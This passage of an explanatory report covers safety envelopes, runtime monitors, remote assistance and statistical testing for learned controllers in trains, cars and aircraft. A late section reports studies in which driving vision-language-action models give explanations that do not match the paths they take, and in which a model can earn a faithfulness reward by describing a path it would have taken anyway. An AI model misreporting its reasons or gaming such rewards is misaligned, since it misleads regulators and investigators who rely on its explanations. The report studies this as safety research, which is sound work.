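If we leave out the brake delay and margin, h for the train can be the distance left minus the braking distance, v²/(2b). Suppose α is 0.1 per second and the train is travelling at 40 m/s. Under the formula, the train may not accelerate with 1,543 m left. With 1,343 m left it must brake at 0.35 m/s² or harder, and with 1,143 m left it must brake at the full 0.7 m/s². A program that enforces the formula changes the network's command only as much as necessary, so it intervenes earlier than a Simplex switch but more gently.

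A larger α would let the network act without correction for longer but require harder braking later. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that safety filters can chatter, or switch rapidly on and off. Limits derived from an overly restrictive barrier function can also hold a vehicle back unnecessarily.

### How far behind should a car stay?

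The best-known set of such limits for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli driver-assistance company, published in 2017. It defines safe distances ahead and to the side, and a "proper response", such as braking, when a car gets too close. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that two cars count as in danger only when both distances are too short, so cars may drive side by side in separate lanes.

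The minimum following distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at b_max. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The car behind travels 10.25 m before it responds, by which time it is doing 21 m/s, and then needs 55.1 m to stop. The car in front stops in 25 m. The required gap is 40.4 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

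| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 0.8 s | 50.0 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s², as it might on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s², as hard as the front car | 12.8 m |

Engineers have to choose which row to use, because the formula doesn't determine it. They can measure how quickly their own car responds, but they can only assume how hard an unknown car in front might brake. If they assume 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², a car following at 40.4 m will hit it at about 23 km/h. They could assume 10 m/s² for every car, but then every car would have to leave more room because some cars have unusually good brakes.

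Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car is 5 m long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,590 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 m, and about 1,170 with gaps of 56.5 m. Choosing these numbers therefore means judging how much risk is acceptable in return for moving traffic, even though the result looks like pure physics. The standard IEEE 2846, from 2022, lists the assumptions that such safety models must include but leaves others to choose their values.

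*SafeCast* (2025) uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. It infers braking limits from recorded traffic, because braking ability varies with the road surface, weather, vehicle and driving style. This avoids unnecessary caution, but the rule is then no longer entirely fixed. If the recordings contain few emergency stops, the inferred limit may understate how hard the car in front can brake.

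Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to keep a car from causing a collision, not to keep it out of every collision. Under RSS, whoever failed to make the proper response is to blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that this rule can misplace blame when a driver helps someone else by departing from the prescribed response. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS's safe distances are deliberately conservative, and that a car that can no longer avoid a collision by braking may still be able to steer away.

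### The rule needs facts about the road

The RSS formula takes the gap and both speeds as given. Track circuits detect which sections of a railway are occupied, but roads have no equivalent. The car itself must detect what is around it, often with a learned model, and the safety envelope may depend on the same model.

A fixed rule can fail to prevent an unsafe manoeuvre if it relies on a learned model to recognise the hazard. Waymo says its learned model describes the scene, including objects and road features, and that this description makes it possible to validate the car's planned path. If the model does not recognise a row of cones as a closure, a path between them may not appear to break any rule. Waymo's cars had a validation layer when they drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. The company has not explained why the layer did not stop them, so a missed closure is only one possible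 reason.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) measured a similar problem in a simulated railway yard, where a neural network read signals from real video images. They tried two safeguards. A shield with a map of all the signals stopped the train if the network reported no signal where the map showed one. A checker used conventional image processing to confirm each signal the network reported. They ran each combination 500 times.

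| Set-up | Runs with no dangerous situation | Distance travelled (simulation units) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 6.4 |
| Network and checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Network and shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Network, shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

With the network alone, no run became dangerous, because the network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist and the train hardly moved. The shield let the train proceed by ignoring signals detected in impossible places, but more than one run in six then became dangerous.

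Adding the checker made matters worse. It rejected every false signal, but also many real ones. In some runs, the network correctly read a signal as "proceed" and then as "stop" when it changed, but the checker rejected the second reading. The shield did not intervene because the train had already detected a signal where the map showed one. Gruteser and colleagues used a fairly weak network, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial system would perform, but the runs show that a second safeguard can stop the first from working.

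### The price of a strict limit

Engineers can avoid relying on learned perception by having the safeguard react to any solid object, as the German AutomatedTrain project does. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested this approach for cars in a simulator (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Their safeguard used a conventional lidar program that is mathematically certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. This guarantee sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

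The researchers made the learned controller overlook an obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safeguard and in none with it. They then moved the obstacle to the next lane, where the car would have passed it safely. The car finished every run without the safeguard but only one in ten with it, because it braked to a stop for the obstacle.

When the safeguard could also use the learned driver's estimate of where the lanes were, the car finished seven runs in ten and still had no collisions. However, the guarantee is weaker if the lane estimate is wrong. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original protection still holds as long as faults in lane detection are separate from faults in obstacle detection. In their tests, both outputs came from one network using the same sensors, so whatever causes errors in one might well cause errors in the other. The guarantee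 also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

Nesti and colleagues made a similar compromise with their rover. They kept the safety zones at its sides small because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only two metres across.

Needless braking can also cause a crash. Suppose a safeguard reacts to a harmless object by braking a car from 20 m/s at 8 m/s². A driver 20 m behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes equally hard, will hit it at a closing speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). RSS controls the gap in front of the car but not how closely another driver follows. Uber had programmed its one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid such false alarms.

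### Some good driving has no rule

Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving lorry company Aurora, uses a lane change to show the limits of written rules. Engineers can easily forbid moving into a space that another vehicle occupies, but it is much harder to write rules for judging whether a driver who slows slightly is making room, or how boldly to move when the exit is close. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, describes a system that learns these judgements from expert drivers but must always obey "invariants", hard rules written by engineers, such as stopping at red lights.

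Even the rule that cars must stop at red lights has exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through. Engineers can add this exception, but the car then has to recognise the officer and interpret the gesture, so the rule again depends on learned perception.

The collision regulations for ships require a "safe speed" without giving a number, and they allow a vessel to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A programmer could replace "safe speed" with a figure for each level of visibility, but no fixed list would cover every case in which a captain should depart from the rules.

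### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the measurements come from simulators, where researchers can run the same learned driver with and without a check. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested one of the simplest designs. Their program compares each command with explicit safety rules just before it reaches the vehicle, and replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Without retraining the driver, this raised the rate of successful runs by 15 per cent and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent. Engineers can trace each intervention to the rule behind it, which would help accident investigators.

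*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reports that a learned planner got into trouble in 103 of 3,625 test scenes. With added safeguards, including a limit that kept the car at a distance from slowing traffic, the number fell to 45. Rules account for only part of this drop, because the developers also changed how the planner turns its output into a path, to keep the car on the road. Much of the decision layer's contribution was to get the car moving again after it had stopped.

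*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a program that refined a learned planner's path before the car followed it. Over 220 routes, the program reduced collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre driven, and the car completed more of each route. Over 36 routes, removing a geometric test of whether a path was feasible raised collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. When the researchers instead removed the part that rewards progress, the car had fewer collisions but moved much less.

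These checks prevented between a third and a little over half of the collisions or incidents. Bansal and colleagues eliminated collisions, but only with stationary obstacles that their lidar program was certain to detect.

Companies have put similar combinations into vehicles without publishing how well the checks work. NVIDIA describes its driver-assistance software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end learned system with a "parallel classical safety stack" beside it. A human driver must still supervise the car. Torc, which develops self-driving lorries, says its hand-coded guardrails strengthen the safety case because people can inspect them. To judge these claims, an outsider would need to know how often the checks intervened, how often they were right to, and what they missed.

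### Can AI make the final decision?

*Rail Engineer* concluded from the 2018 seminar that AI can never make the final decision on safety, which matched the standards of the time. Erskine and Milburn reported in 2019 that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, advised against AI above the lowest of its four safety levels. Braband and Schäbe, two German railway safety specialists, wrote in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022) that nobody had yet won approval for an AI that made a safety decision alone, and that outside test areas a person must always be able to overrule the AI.

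The claim was already doubtful for roads. Waymo had been carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and the final check in its cars is not purely programmed either. So "never" does not accurately describe what companies do or what regulators permit.

A fixed rule can have final control over a train's speed, a set of points or the distance to a solid object, because simple equipment can measure these. It would be reckless to let a network override an interlocking just to avoid delaying a train. But if a rule requires a car to stop for pedestrians and a network decides what counts as a pedestrian, the network in effect makes the final decision whenever it detects none. A fixed rule could still help if the car could detect when something was unfamiliar and slow down before relying on the network.

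## How can a system recognise the unfamiliar, and what should it do then?

A network's confidence score does not show how familiar an input is, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that estimates how unfamiliar each input is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the monitor triggers a response, such as slowing the vehicle or calling for help.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

The most direct measure is distance from the training data. Suppose the speeds in the braking network's examples average 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 5. A train at 50 m/s is four standard deviations from the average, so the monitor raises an alarm. Combinations matter too. A speed of 40 m/s is ordinary, and so is a distance of 50 m from the stopping point, but a train doing 40 m/s with 50 m left is in serious trouble. The Mahalanobis distance, D, allows for this:

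D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current inputs, μ is the list of their averages in training, and Σ describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Comparing raw pixels reveals little about what a camera image shows, so the monitor usually compares numbers from one of the network's later layers. It can then miss unfamiliar conditions, because a network trained to tell pedestrians from vehicles may not have kept the information that the street is full of smoke.

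Engineers can also train several networks on the same examples, starting from different random weights, and measure how much their outputs differ. Five braking networks might all command about 0.3 at 40 m/s, where the training data has plenty of examples, and anything from 0.1 to 0.9 at 50 m/s, where it has none. Five networks take five times as much computing as one, and they can all produce the same wrong output because they were trained on the same data.

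Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and a network's attempt to rebuild it after compressing it into a few hundred numbers. A network trained only on ordinary railway scenes should rebuild rails and sleepers well and a fallen tree badly, so a large error suggests that something is unfamiliar. But the error also depends on how detailed the scene is, which makes the method less reliable. Thin fog is easy to rebuild even if no training picture contained any, while a familiar hedge is hard because it has thousands of leaves.

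A calibrated prediction set lists every answer that is plausible given the network's output. To build one by conformal prediction, engineers run the network on, say, 999 labelled images that it did not train on, and record the probability it gave to the correct label for each. Suppose the 50th lowest of these probabilities is 20 per cent. If the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20 per cent, it will contain the correct label for at least 95 per cent of new images from the same conditions.

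In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, then a safety expert at Bosch, described a case where this would help. A classifier might rate an object as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian, and in the next, almost identical frame rate it as 26 per cent pedestrian and 67 per cent road sign. The first prediction set would contain only "pedestrian". The second would contain both labels, so the car would have a reason not to treat the object as a sign. However, the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds when conditions differ from those of the 999 images, which is when a monitor is most needed.

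Burton also proposed simpler checks that a programmer can write, such as comparing camera data with radar data, or raising an alarm if a pedestrian in the middle of the picture disappears within milliseconds. A check for sudden changes might have caught the Uber software repeatedly reclassifying Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

### What false alarms cost a fleet

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer unfamiliar situations but raises more false alarms, and a fleet gives it many chances to raise them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's 3,000 cars were driving over four million miles a week that February. At an assumed average of 20 mph, four million miles is 200,000 hours of driving a week, or 720 million seconds.

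Suppose a monitor calculates an unfamiliarity score every second. Scores in familiar situations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores in unfamiliar situations average 3 with the same spread.

| Alarm threshold | Unfamiliar situations missed | Familiar seconds that trigger an alarm | False alarms per week | False alarms per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 16 million | 41 |
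| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 970,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.003% | 23,000 | 1 in 18 rides |
| 4.75 | 96% | 0.0001% | 730 | 1 in 550 rides |

If the car stopped at every alarm, a threshold of 3 would needlessly interrupt the average ride more than twice and still miss half of the unfamiliar situations. A threshold of 4 would raise a false alarm in only about three familiar seconds out of 100,000, but fewer than 3 in 100 of its alarms would be genuine if each car meets something unfamiliar every 1,000 miles. At that rate, the fleet would meet 4,000 unfamiliar situations a week, and the monitor would catch about 640 of them and raise 23,000 false alarms. In practice, false alarms would tend to come in bursts, because one second of driving resembles the next, so there would be fewer separate stops than the table suggests.

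Improving the scoring method helps far more than adjusting the threshold. If unfamiliar situations scored 6 on average instead of 3, a threshold of 4.75 would miss only 11 per cent of them, with the same 730 false alarms a week.

Monitors can also gather evidence over several readings before raising an alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this with the errors in a car's predictions of how other road users will move. It judges a monitor by its detection delay and by the average time between false alarms. In the standard theory of such monitors,

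delay ≈ ln(N) / D

where the delay is measured in readings, N is the average number of readings between false alarms, and D expresses how much the errors change in an unfamiliar situation. D is 0.5 if the average error rises by one standard deviation. With ten readings a second and one false alarm an hour, N is 36,000 and the delay is 21 readings, or 2.1 seconds. With one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the delay is 3.5 seconds. The extra 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 28 m, makes false alarms a thousand times rarer.

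This calculation is optimistic because it treats the readings as independent, and because a monitor cannot score a prediction until the other road user has moved. Prediction errors also vary in ordinary driving. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) models them as switching between modes with different averages. It grades driving datasets as easy, moderate or hard for detection by how far apart the modes are and how much the errors vary within each. Without such a model, a monitor could flag a difficult but familiar junction as unfamiliar.

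### Detecting obstacles on roads and railways

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, review methods that mark the pixels belonging to unknown objects on the road. They compare results on two public sets of test pictures, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and a version of LostAndFound. Researchers commonly set a method's threshold so that it catches 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, then measure what share of the other pixels it wrongly marks. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan track, that share was below 1 per cent for several methods from 2023 and 2024.

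This is good performance on a narrow task. If half a million pixels show road, an error rate of 0.5 per cent means 2,500 wrong pixels. They might do no harm if scattered across the picture, but in one patch they could look like an object and make the car brake. The test also covers only objects on the road surface, not, for example, a police officer's gesture.

Accuracy is an especially poor measure on railways, where nearly all the track is clear. If one picture in 10,000 shows an obstacle, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99 per cent accurate. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes a framework for evaluating anomaly detection systems on more than standard accuracy.

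*RailVQA* (2026) describes a rail system that uses a language model as its fallback. In one test, a conventional detector reported no objects in 20 successive frames, although a bicycle was lying across the rails. The software then labelled the detector unreliable and instructed the language model to rely on the pictures alone, and the model correctly identified the bicycle and the danger of hitting it. But the instruction listed bicycles, along with rocks and debris, as things the detector often misses. The fallback also appears to start whenever the detector finds no people or cars, which is normal on a railway and therefore a poor sign of unfamiliarity.

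### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down is the mildest response. If a car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 43 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 13 m from 10 m/s. Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes five seconds and 75 m, so the alarm has to come early. Slowing also gives the perception software more time to identify what is ahead, but if it never does, the car still enters the closed lane, though more slowly. On a freeway, slowing down can also cause a rear-end collision.

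A vehicle that cannot continue safely should reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means a stop. Stopping from 20 m/s with ordinary braking of 3 m/s² takes about seven seconds and 67 m. Reaching the roadside can take much longer, since the car may have to wait for a gap in the next lane.

China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, specifies where a car should try to stop if its human user fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim for the roadside, where it will not obstruct traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. Even with a sensible order of preference, the right choice depends on what the car has detected. A Cruise robotaxi, for example, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

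Stopping can keep a driverless car's passengers safe but still block a fire engine. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. In its letter to the industry, quoted by Carrier Management (2026), the regulator called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

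Trains can stop in bad places too. In October 2026 a technical fault left a passenger train standing in a tunnel on the Madrid–Levante route, with its lights and air conditioning off to save energy, according to passengers cited in *Madrid-Levante train stuck inside tunnel* (Manzano, 2026). Learned control was not involved, but a monitor that stopped trains at every alarm would sooner or later stop one in a tunnel. The consequences can be far worse if there is a fire. At Kaprun in Austria in 2000, a burning funicular train lost hydraulic pressure and stopped automatically inside a tunnel, and 155 people died. Railways therefore generally prefer a burning train to leave the tunnel before it stops.

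An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and the nearest equivalent, landing, may be many minutes away. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, fly a small aircraft there and land it if the pilot becomes incapacitated. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies runtime monitors to camera-guided landings. If such a monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft could abandon the approach and climb, provided it had enough height and fuel, but it would still have to land somewhere.

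### Handing over to a person on board

If a car has a driver, the controller can sound a warning and ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on such handovers, found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 82 m in 2.72 seconds and 594 m in 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they have been doing something mentally demanding.

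The review also cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which average response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of the drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading an email would respond. A designer also has to allow for slow drivers, because about half of drivers may take longer than a typical time.

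A driver can have their hands on the wheel without understanding what is happening. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, because mental workload and understanding of the situation also affect how well people drive afterwards.

Trained professionals can struggle with this too. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot, a programmed system, correctly detected that the readings were unreliable and disconnected. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. They had far longer to respond than a motorist would, but the automation had given them control when the situation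 was hardest to understand.

### Asking a remote operator

Robotaxis have no driver on board, so they send questions to people in an operations centre. Waymo's agents give information or suggest a path, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Aurora's lorries, which should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers. Tesla goes further and lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

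The investigation found average one-way transmission delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. It treats these delays as a serious safety risk, which they would be for someone steering a moving car remotely, but they matter less for advice. A car at 20 m/s travels 3 m during a 150-millisecond delay, while a person needs seconds to look at the pictures and decide. In a letter to the senator that appears alongside Interiano's, Waymo said that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds" and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. All seven companies refused to disclose how often people assist their cars.

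Remote help fails when too many cars need it at once. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If each request takes half a minute, 70 people can answer 140 a minute. That is plenty when cars run into trouble independently, but if 1,000 cars sent a request at the same moment, the last would wait about seven minutes.

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion. Koopman, in Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather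 than an apparent software fault. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that this is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

A remote operator can also be wrong. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 acted on an agent's wrong answer, although all seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if a cyclist is in the way, but it is harder for it to reject an answer about what it is looking at, since it asked because its own perception was uncertain.

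### Reasoning through the scene

The newest response is to have the car's own model interpret an unusual scene. A vision-language-action model takes in camera pictures, writes a short explanation, and then produces a path. It might write that the car should move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. Such models build on a language model trained on far more than driving, so they may have useful knowledge about situations missing from the driving data.

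NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) was an early large test of the idea. The company fine-tuned one version of its model on 700,000 video segments with explanations that linked each driving decision to its causes, and compared it with a version that learned only paths. Each version proposed six paths for the next six seconds. In difficult scenes, the best of the six was on average 0.868 m from the human driver's path, compared with 0.994 m for the version without reasoning, an improvement of 12 per cent. This measure is generous, because a car has to pick one path without knowing which is best.

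NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios:

| | Paths only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Average distance between either event | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, leaving out encounters that were not the model's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

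The reduction in driving off the road looks real. The difference in close encounters is well within the margin of error, and the last row shows practically no difference. The simulated traffic followed its recorded paths whatever the car did, so these runs could not test how well the model handled people reacting to it.

On a test vehicle, the whole calculation took 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time use, so the explanations have to be short. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s would travel 60 m if its model wrote for three seconds before making a decision.

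### Does the stated reason drive the action?

Nobody can read a learned controller, and an explanation in plain words helps with this problem only if the car acts on the explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual information, and the path does not depend on the text.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models whose explanations could affect the path they chose. They kept the pictures the same, changed the model's explanation, and measured how far the path moved. An edit might replace "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the way ahead was clear. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning, to exclude sensitivity to wording alone.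 They then compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, the meaning of the explanation had a modest influence on the path. Changing it moved the path by 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA, another of the models, the presence of an explanation mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the explanation moved the path by an average of 0.67 m on one dataset, while reversing its meaning with a fixed template moved it by 0.04 m.

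The researchers also checked whether the cars went in the direction they had stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about as often as chance. The measure may explain part of this poor result, because it recorded whether the path ended to the left or right of where the car was pointing at the start. A car that moved slightly left around a truck on a right-hand bend would still count as going right. But the paths that followed "left" and "right" ended, at the median, only a centimetre apart.

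In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased from the video the object that the model had given as its reason. The new explanations never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the models do describe what is in the picture. But the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new explanation.

Training can make a model's explanations match its actions more closely. When NVIDIA rewarded its model only for good explanations, a grader's average score for them rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their consistency with the model's path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that figure to 0.85. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) similarly adds a reward for faithful reasoning, which a separate critic model scores. However, a model can earn these rewards by learning to describe a path it would have taken anyway, so a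 consistent explanation did not necessarily cause the action.

A good explanation is also weak evidence of good driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. A green light is a reason to proceed, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could become a reason to stop, and a parked van may be irrelevant. Most questions had only two possible answers, yet the best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more accurately did not predict better paths.

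Training on explanations may improve the model's internal picture of the scene, so the measured gains in driving could be real even if the written reasons have little to do with them. But without tests like these, a regulator or accident investigator should not accept a sentence such as "the lane ahead is clear" as the cause of what the car did. A simple program could at least compare the stated manoeuvre with the planned path and raise an alarm when they conflict. With a model like Alpamayo-1.5, this might happen in half the scenes where the stated manoeuvre was to go left or right.

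### The default is a design decision

Designers cannot foresee every unfamiliar situation, but they decide in advance how the vehicle will respond to an alarm. Suppose 3 alarms in 100 are genuine, roughly as at the threshold of 4 above. Suppose also that a needless stop in a quiet street does 1 unit of harm, and driving on after a genuine alarm does 100 units on average. Over 100 alarms, driving on causes 300 units of harm and stopping causes about 97, if stopping prevents all the harm in the genuine cases. On a freeway, where a needless stop might do five times as much harm, stopping causes about 485 units and is worse than driving on.

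Someone has to choose the figures of 100 and 5, or a default that implies them. The choice also affects who bears the risk. Stopping at every doubt mainly protects passengers and anyone in front of the car, but it endangers drivers behind it and people waiting for an ambulance that cannot get past. The people put at risk are not the company's customers and never agreed to it.

A company would have to justify a written rule that told its cars to block a fire engine in some circumstances. A default that has the same effect needs the same justification, even if nobody foresaw the particular situation. The designers should be able to state who approved the default, where it does not apply, and what harm they expect from stopping, slowing and continuing. They can do this without predicting each strange event, just as railway engineers can decide that a burning train should not stop in a tunnel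 even though they do not know what will catch fire.

The justification also has to be revised as the service grows. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said that it had introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Requesting confirmation was a reasonable default for a small fleet. A written justification would have had to state how many requests the staff could answer at once, and somebody could then have compared that figure with the number of cars on the road.

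## How safe must a learned controller be, and how much testing would show it?

Before Waymo's cars return to California's freeways, the DMV has to decide how often they may mishandle a closed lane. It also needs enough evidence to tell whether they stay within that limit. A short calculation gives the amount of driving required.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a controller causes deaths at a rate of R per mile, and every mile carries the same risk. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn) when R is small. If that chance is only 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising for a controller this dangerous. Engineers can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below R. Setting e^(−Rn) to 0.05 gives

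n = −ln(0.05)/R ≈ 3/R

| Benchmark | Rate | Driving or flying needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| US road deaths, 2013 | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| US road deaths, 2022 | 1.34 per 100 million miles | 224 million miles |
| Reported US road injuries, 2013 | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Reported US crashes, 2013 | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
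| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The 2013 figures come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, can cover that distance in about 16 months. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to reach 3 billion hours.

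A single death during the test raises the requirement from 275 to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million. It takes far more driving to show that a controller is slightly better than people. Kalra and Paddock ask how many miles would give an 80 per cent chance of proving the improvement with 95 per cent confidence:

| True improvement on the human death rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|
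| 5% | 215 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 80% | about 0.6 billion |

The figures for 10 and 80 per cent apply their method to new cases. The last row uses exact probabilities because their approximation fails when there are very few deaths. The table shows that a large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one.

The benchmark also changes over time. The death rate on American roads was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate of between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with no improvement over that period.

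Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND study posted on a safety engineers' mailing list. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. This cuts the test to a practical length, but it assumes that a learned controller's crashes are no deadlier than a person's. Uber's car in Tempe hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph after barely slowing. A controller that rarely crashes could still be deadly if many of its crashes were like that one.

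### Why programmed software needs fewer test hours

Nobody tests flight control software for 3 billion hours. In 1993 NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing could not establish such a low failure rate for programmed software either. Regulators accept the software because reviewers can check its rules and code against written requirements. Tests then mainly have to catch coding mistakes and measure a few physical quantities, such as the train's deceleration.

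This design evidence gives engineers confidence but not a measured failure rate, and the confidence can be misplaced, as it was with the 737 MAX. A learned controller mostly lacks such evidence, so its developers have to run it on many examples and count the errors. The argument that a learned perception system is safe therefore depends mostly on these statistics.

A safety envelope can reduce the amount of testing a network needs. Suppose the limit on dangerous failures is one per billion hours, and the envelope blocks all but one in a thousand of the network's dangerous commands. The network then has to issue fewer than one dangerous command per million hours, which takes 3 million hours of testing to show instead of 3 billion. This calculation works only if the envelope doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the network, which is doubtful when both use the same cameras.

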